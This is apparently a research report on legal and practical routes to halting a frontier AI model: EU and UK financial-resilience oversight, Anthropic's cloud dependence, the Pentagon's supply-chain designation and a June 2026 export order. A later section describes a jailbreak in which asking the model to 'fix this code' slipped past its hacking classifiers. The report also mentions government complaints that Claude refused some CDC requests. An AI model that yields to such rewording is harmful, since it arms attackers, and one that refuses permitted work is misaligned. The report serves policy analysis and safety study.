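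After an inspection, the lead overseer has three months to issue recommendations, and the provider has 60 days to respond. If a bank then fails to address the risk, its supervisor must warn it that an order may follow within another 60 days. If everyone used the full time, the order would come about seven months after the inspection ended. The supervisor must also give the bank time to adjust its contracts and carry out its exit plan.

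### Oversight in 2026 and the UK's version

The main development in 2026 has been a move towards including AI developers. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a Paris conference on 2 December indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the three authorities' joint oversight, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining, but there was no timetable. Earlier that autumn, the authorities named dependence on outside suppliers and emerging technologies among the main weaknesses of the EU's financial system, in the EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026).

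Under DORA, a provider that is not on the list of critical providers can apply for designation, and the authorities must decide within six months. Designation brings inspections and fees, but an AI developer could find it easier to sell to banks if the banks' supervisors were already examining it.

Much less is public about the inspections themselves. When EIOPA announced the list, it said examinations would follow, but Business Quarter's account of the Paris conference mentions no findings or penalties. There is little evidence so far of how a hyperscaler would respond to a recommendation it disliked.

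The UK started later than the EU but has moved quickly. Regulations that took effect on 13 July 2026 designated the European or British subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). Five more designations in November brought the total to nine, Wraight reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

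In the UK, the Treasury decides which providers to designate as critical, usually on the regulators' advice. It considers whether disruption at a provider could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee the provider together. The cloud companies have to test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, Tech Monitor reported.

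Under a 2023 UK law, British regulators can direct a designated provider to do something or refrain from doing it, and they can restrict its services to financial firms if it breaks the rules. They could therefore act against a cloud company itself, where EU regulators would have to act through each bank. However, the regime covers services to the UK financial sector, so it would be a poor basis for stopping a model that hospitals and software companies also used.

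In January 2026 the EU authorities and the British regulators signed an agreement to cooperate on oversight, which should help them avoid giving the same cloud company conflicting instructions. Such an agreement would not help much with a data centre in the United States unless the US authorities also took part.

### An index of Anthropic's dependence on its hosts

Supervisors examine how heavily customers depend on a few suppliers, and the same question applies to an AI developer and its cloud hosts. A common measure of this concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to study competition. It squares each supplier's percentage share and adds the results, so larger suppliers count for much more than smaller ones. A customer with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one that divides its spending evenly among a hundred scores 100.

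In November 2026 Anthropic's four largest cloud commitments, under contracts of varying kinds, came to $396.7 billion.

| Commitment | Share of the four | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| $121.3 billion | 30.6% | 935 |
| $120.5 billion | 30.4% | 923 |
| $110.0 billion | 27.7% | 769 |
| $44.9 billion | 11.3% | 128 |
| **Total: $396.7 billion** | **100%** | **2,755** |

Four equal commitments would score 2,500, the lowest possible with four hosts. Anthropic's score of 2,755 is close to that and equivalent to about 3.6 hosts of equal size. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, but that threshold is for companies competing to sell something. It doesn't define a safe level of dependence for one buyer, and no buyer with only four suppliers could score below it.

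The result suggests that Anthropic has spread its commitments well, but the index measures money owed over several years. It doesn't show how many chips each host supplies today or what Anthropic uses them for. The host with the smallest commitment might be running a large share of Claude's current traffic, while a larger commitment might be for buildings still under construction.

The index also does not measure how easily one host could replace another. It treats spending with different hosts as interchangeable, so it leaves out the work of adapting software to another host's chips and the shortage of idle chips.

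Hosts can also share a weakness. Two cloud companies that rely on Nvidia's GPUs count as separate suppliers in the index, although a shortage or a security flaw in those chips could affect both. As a hypothetical example, if the hosts with the two smaller commitments shared such a weakness, counting them as one supplier would raise the index to about 3,380.

The calculation's most important omission for a halt is government power over the hosts. Anthropic's main hosts are American companies, and the US government could try to give all of them the same order. If the calculation grouped the hosts by the government with the most power over them, the four would count as one and the index would be 10,000. A fifth American host would better protect Anthropic from a power failure but would do little to protect it from a US government order.

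Supervisors prefer a low index because the customer can then survive losing any one supplier, but this also makes it harder for one host to halt a model. A host acting alone could do so most easily if the index were 10,000.

### Using a continuity law to halt a model

DORA's powers would achieve only part of a serving halt. If every national supervisor made its banks stop using Petrel, Tarn would lose its European financial customers but could keep serving everyone else.

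The lead overseers' case for a halt would also depend on the reason for it, because they assess the technology risks that a provider poses to financial firms. If Petrel leaked the bank's customer records, its flaws would clearly fall within their remit. If it helped strangers attack hospitals, the overseers would have a much weaker case for acting, even though the danger to the public might be greater. They could perhaps argue that the same attacks threatened banks, but they would still have to go through the slow sequence of recommendations and warnings.

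DORA could make it harder for a developer to halt its own model. Suppose Tarn found that Petrel was dangerous and wanted to withdraw it the same day. A European bank using Petrel for an important function would have a contract requiring its provider to keep the service running for a transition period. Tarn or Cloud A might have to choose between breaking the contract and leaving a dangerous model running. Lawyers could write an exception for safety or government orders, but the bank would want to keep it narrow, since a sudden withdrawal is one of the events its exit plan is meant to cover.

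If the authorities designated Tarn itself, they might also press it to use more hosts and to switch traffic between them automatically, which would make it harder for any one host to stop Petrel.

DORA's preamble describes its oversight system as suitable only for digital resilience in finance and warns against copying it, even in other areas of financial services. The EU could still use similar inspection powers in a future AI law, but the preamble makes it harder to argue that the existing law already provides a way to halt an AI model.

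The preparations that DORA requires would still be useful in a halt. A government deciding whether to stop a widely used model would want to know which essential services depended on it, and the registers provide some of that information for finance. DORA does not require such registers from hospitals, power companies or public offices. Exit plans would help even more. If the bank had already tested a second model on its payments, an official could halt Petrel without leaving the bank unable to detect fraud, and would have less reason to delay.

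Both aims may also be achievable, because the bank needs fraud screening but not necessarily Petrel. Tarn could keep an older, safer model ready on the same machines and move the bank to it when withdrawing Petrel. The contract could define this as continuing the service, and the bank could include the older model in its regular tests. This would work less well if officials wanted to halt all of Tarn's models, or if the danger came from a flaw that the older model shared. The bank would then need a model from another developer, preferably one that did not depend on the same host.

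## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic through its customers, much as DORA lets European supervisors act through banks. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department's head, Pete Hegseth, also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so the ban could have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing power without anyone issuing an order about a model.

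### The dispute over two uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history of the dispute. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and attack a target by itself.

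In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. The Pentagon considered the restrictions unnecessary because military policy and legislation already covered these uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

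On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat shows that a government may want to keep a model running against its developer's wishes.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and similar users would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and the wider ban on contractors.

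### Two laws and their reach

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| The harm | Sabotage or subversion of a national security system | Sabotage or other manipulation of information technology |
| What officials can do | Exclude a supplier from work on national security systems | Bar an agency's contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
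| Required finding | Less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Latest ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Officials usually apply the "supply-chain risk" label to companies they suspect of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic appears to be the first American company to receive it publicly.

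Neither law lets the Pentagon control a contractor's other business. Suppose an engineering firm builds satellites for the military and booking software for hotels. The designation would keep Claude out of the satellites' control systems, but the firm could still use it for the booking software. Under Hegseth's announcement, the firm could not have bought Claude at all.

The government's lawyers later took a much narrower position than Hegseth had. They accepted in court that military contractors could use Claude for other federal work and for commercial customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. They also said the designation under the 2010 law would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, though the Pentagon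 could still forbid that separately.

### What a ban on all business would have done

In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Hegseth's post barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Renting chips to Anthropic and reselling Claude are both commercial activities, so the post, taken literally, required each of Anthropic's three main hosts to stop doing business with either Anthropic or the military.

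If all three had dropped Anthropic, Claude's customers would have lost access, Anthropic's staff would have lost most of the machines they used, and training would have stopped. That is close to a full halt. Anthropic would have kept any weights it could copy in time and the legal right to run Claude, but it would have needed a host with a very large number of idle chips and no military business, and such a host may not have existed.

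The government later conceded that no statute supported this part of the announcement. But Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, noted that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors and could still have enforced the ban by quietly declining to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer would not agree to an order blocking the ban and told Lin that the department "will take action as needed".

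A cloud company choosing between Anthropic and the Pentagon on revenue alone might have kept Anthropic. By November 2026, even the smallest of Anthropic's four largest cloud commitments was about five times the maximum value of the Pentagon contracts that four companies share. But the commitments may have been smaller in March, and the cloud companies sell the government far more than those contracts cover. An angry administration could also have used export licences, competition cases or data-centre permits against them.

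### How the hosts responded

Microsoft, Google and Amazon did not drop Claude. In the first week of March, Microsoft reportedly said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon reportedly gave similar assurances about work unrelated to defence. Microsoft also reportedly supported Anthropic's request for a temporary court order.

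Their later dealings with Anthropic fit those statements. While the lawsuits were under way, Google committed more money to Anthropic, AWS began selling Fable 5, and Microsoft kept Claude in Foundry. SpaceX, another large military contractor, agreed to become a host.

The hosts were less visible in the Washington case, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not file in their own names. Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of Google and OpenAI in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

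The hosts' loyalty is only modest evidence that they would resist a government that wanted to stop a model. They had a strong legal argument that the designation did not restrict their commercial business, and the government's lawyers soon agreed. Lin's preliminary injunction also protected them from 26 March by temporarily suspending the government's measures. They would find it much harder to refuse a valid order addressed to them.

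Companies with less at stake in Anthropic were more easily frightened. Before the injunction, military contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Law firms had advised clients that the measures might apply very broadly, so leaving was safer than waiting for a court to decide.

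Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended the measures by then. Anthropic still warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

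### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government was mainly concerned that the military might come to rely on a model whose developer objected to how the military used it. In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government also told the appeals court that Anthropic might cut off the military or its suppliers at any time because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

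The Pentagon pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement.

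Anthropic answered that it could not interfere with an operation. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't access it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with its partners to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question, and had repeatedly offered to help the department change suppliers.

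The government did not contest Anthropic's account of its technical access. It argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. This is hard to rule out for any AI model, because nobody can read a model's weights and predict everything it will do. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other developer's model. It singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company.

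Anthropic's defence also implies that if the company discovered that a version of Claude on the Pentagon's systems was dangerous, it could warn the department and refuse to supply a successor, but could not switch that version off. Only the Pentagon or the companies running its machines could do that. A developer's promise to halt a model everywhere is therefore less reliable once a government has its own copy.

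### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Lin granted the preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

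The two decisions left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that military contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism of the government, and had given Anthropic no fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition, because Congress had been concerned about adversaries secretly tampering with equipment, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

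The government's conduct weakened its argument. The four-page memo supporting the designation was dated one business day after Hegseth announced it. The department's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Officials later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time, for sensitive work.

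Lin made her injunction permanent and refused to delay it even briefly for an appeal, according to the law firm Jones Walker. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means. Michael responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right insofar as the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

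The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and the argument over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI, and had given it a fair opportunity to object. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

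The courts reached different results partly because the laws differ. The 2018 law covers "any person" who might manipulate how a product works, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The judges also emphasised different restrictions. Lin focused on the two contractual limits, which Anthropic has no technical way to enforce. Katsas gave more weight to the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, which affect what the model will do.

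Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

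The September ruling, if it stands, could also affect the cloud hosts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract. If Microsoft insisted in a Pentagon contract on the surveillance limit it enforced against Unit 8200, the department could perhaps use the same argument to exclude it. CCIA, one of the trade associations that had supported Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what now counts as a risk.

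### How long the Pentagon needed to replace Claude

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The Pentagon could not move that quickly because Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

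On 15 June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). That was 108 days after Trump's post. At the same average pace, the whole move would have taken about 162 days and finished in early August. The last third may well have taken longer, since an organisation usually moves its easiest work first.

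The figure comes from the Pentagon, which had a reason to make the move look easy. It announced the figure days after the government's export order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The Pentagon did not define "workflow", so a tool for summarising emails might count as much as one for planning operations. The figure also doesn't show what the move cost or whether the replacements worked as well.

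Even so, the Pentagon had unusually good conditions for replacing a model. It had a large budget, strong political pressure to finish, other developers that had accepted its terms, and a supplier that offered to help. Most importantly, it could keep using Claude in the meantime. Hegseth required Anthropic to continue its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Anthropic pointed out in court that this was an odd way to treat a supplier deemed dangerous, although suddenly withdrawing Claude during a war could have been dangerous too.

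A hospital or power company that lost Claude overnight would not have that time. If it depended on the model as heavily as the Pentagon did, it could spend months with some of its systems missing or working badly. The Pentagon has since said it will no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", which should make losing any one developer's models much less disruptive.

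## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The Pentagon's measures had put pressure on Anthropic through its customers and hosts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic directly, by letter, to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer in the world less than five hours after the letter arrived, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. A warning from Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and invests in the company, led to the order.

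### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of companies that defend important software and infrastructure, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. To stop the public from using it that way, Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them cautiously, and at launch they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

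Anthropic's relations with the security agencies were already poor. It had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, that would receive an earlier Mythos model, and officials had approved the list. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

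In the week of the release, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the method, drawing on a blog post by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. A model has to find a flaw before fixing it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws in other people's software.

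Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, which he did that day. Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because hackers using it could threaten the financial system.

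Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official said officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not explain the threat. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic could fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor and left both models running past the deadline.

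| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, 9:26 p.m. | AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
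| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with the clouds following |

### Why a ban on foreigners stopped the models for everyone

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The commerce department has often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was much broader. It required a licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

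US export rules also cover foreigners inside the United States. Giving one of them controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A Canadian engineer working in Anthropic's San Francisco office on a temporary visa would therefore have needed a licence to use Fable 5, as would a foreign employee of any American customer.

The letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic would have risked prosecution if it had kept the models running and misjudged the nationality of even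 a few users.

The worldwide halt therefore depended partly on what Anthropic knew about its customers. A developer that had already verified customers' nationality could have kept serving many Americans under the same order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed nationality checks. If many adopt them, a similar order in the future might stop a model only for foreigners.

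### Doubts about the government's authority

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Lutnick also cited a rule on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services, and wrote that officials feared such services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models.

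The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Fable 5's customers send questions and receive answers, but never receive the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department issued opinions that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions were still on the department's website. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

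The government could answer that a foreign company might copy much of the model's ability without seeing the weights. In a process called distillation, the company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak, because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay adds that Anthropic might have used an exemption for widely distributed software.

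The government had a better case for applying the order to the foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. An order limited to those employees would have disrupted Anthropic's research without cutting off any customers.

The military intelligence rule was also an odd basis for a worldwide ban, since it concerns a specific list of countries. Mayer Brown accepted that the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual support, but found no precedent for using the rule to require licences for every foreigner. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

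On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking whether the department had followed the 2018 act's requirements for consultation and public notice, and what would persuade it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). One of the four, Ted Lieu, is the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, so they were not all opposed to halting models in principle.

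Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, brought the legal challenge against the government on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, probably before a court could decide whether they were lawful, so the government could try the same legal theory again. Anthropic told investors that similar actions could recur, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

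These doubts delayed the halt by a few hours at most. Anthropic publicly disputed the government's reasons that night but called the order a legal directive and obeyed it. A company that faces criminal penalties will usually comply with an order before contesting it, so the order can stop a model for weeks even if a court would eventually overturn it.

### How the clouds carried out the halt

On Bedrock, where AWS operates the copies of the models, Anthropic had to ask AWS to cut off access. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces AWS's 9:26 p.m. notice, in which AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", and that other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still worked.

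AWS posted the notice about four hours after the letter arrived. Talks may have taken up much of that time, since Axios reported that Amodei and other Anthropic officials kept arguing with the administration after learning it would impose the controls. The public record doesn't show how long AWS needed once Anthropic asked.

Lutnick addressed the letter to Amodei. It is unclear whether the letter also bound AWS, which was running its own copies of the models, but AWS had little reason to test this by continuing to sell them to foreigners. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also lost access. Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry, so it could probably have stopped the models there without Microsoft's help.

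No cloud company is known to have objected. Because the developer and all three hosts cooperated, this was close to the easiest kind of worldwide halt for a government to achieve. It provides no evidence that a government could have stopped the models if Anthropic had refused or had run them in a country whose government opposed the order.

The order also halted only the serving of the models. The letter did not require Anthropic or its hosts to delete or move the weights, and no public account suggests that they did. Foreign employees had to stop using the two models, but American employees could legally continue. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said all its other models would keep running.

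Fable 5 almost certainly kept running inside Anthropic too. Over the next two weeks, the company built a new classifier to protect it and measured how often the classifier blocked Amazon's method. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. A full halt would have prevented this work, and Anthropic would have needed another way to show that the model was safe to bring back.

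### Amazon's part

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic by June. Its stake and its income from hosting and resale gave it reasons to want Fable 5 to succeed, but Amazon also raised the alarm.

Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks and that the company keeps those conversations private. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all developers' frontier models. By this account, the government turned a general warning into an order against one company.

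Axios' sources said Amazon acted more deliberately, calling officials on Thursday night to share its report. People close to Amazon have a reason to make the warning sound unplanned, especially since some of its employees were joking that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic. But Axios also reported that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, so Amazon's warning may not have been enough on its own.

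The simplest explanation is that Amazon was worried about security. AWS runs systems for banks, companies and government agencies, which could all suffer if Fable 5 helped attackers find flaws. Amazon had been among the first companies in Project Glasswing, so it already knew what Mythos models could do. It also had to protect itself, because if somebody had used Fable 5 through Bedrock to attack a hospital, the model would have been running on Amazon's machines, and officials would have asked what Amazon knew.

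Commercial rivalry seems a less likely motive. Amazon sells its own Nova models, but a few weeks of extra Nova sales would hardly have offset a serious fall in the value of its Anthropic stake. Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, though it is unclear whether he expected anything like a ban. Kahn adds that no outsider has established why Amazon tested the safeguards or exactly when it first contacted Anthropic.

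Amazon does not seem to have used its own power to halt the model. It could probably have withdrawn Fable 5 from Bedrock as soon as its researchers found the jailbreak, but customers apparently still had access on Friday evening, when Anthropic asked AWS to revoke it. Withdrawing the model from Bedrock would have achieved much less than a halt on every cloud, since it was available elsewhere. Jassy helped bring about that wider halt by speaking to Bessent, whether or not he wanted this result.

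A host can therefore affect whether a model keeps running even if it does nothing to the servers. Amazon had researchers who could test Fable 5 within days of its release and a chief executive who could reach the Treasury secretary the same afternoon. Few of Anthropic's other critics had either. A host with a competing model could abuse this position by exaggerating a flaw to officials who had no time to check.

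### How serious the jailbreak was

The administration maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level. That argument has some force, because Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have gained unusually powerful capabilities. If three ordinary words could defeat one safeguard, officials could reasonably wonder how much further a determined attacker could get.

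The government was also unhappy with Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Consulting Moussouris may have made things worse for Anthropic. Kahn reports that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

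In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said the flaws Amazon had found were minor, already known, and simple enough for other public models to find without a jailbreak. When Anthropic later tested this, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Amazon had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

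Anthropic also felt that it had done what the government asked before the release. Officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. A source told Axios only that the government had received several notices and had not objected. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

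Many security researchers agreed with Anthropic. Moussouris wrote that defenders need to ask a model to fix bugs, explain the fixes and write tests for them, and that the researchers had done little more than this. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 people eventually signed it, including security staff at Nvidia, Adobe and Google. The signers argued that AI models had been finding bugs and writing working attacks at superhuman levels since the previous year, so taking Fable 5 away would hurt defenders more than attackers.

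These critics had some interest in the outcome. Anthropic chose Moussouris and gave her the report, and many of the signatories wanted to use the model in their work. Their claim that Mythos models are not uniquely good at hacking is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5. But the critics and Anthropic could both be right about the jailbreak, because Amazon's method did not unlock the model's most dangerous ability, which is to find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack without human help.

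On the public evidence, the jailbreak was minor. The government may have had other evidence, but Bloomberg found that Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The fix also suggests that the problem was narrow. Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, and the government accepted this even though other jailbreaks almost certainly exist.

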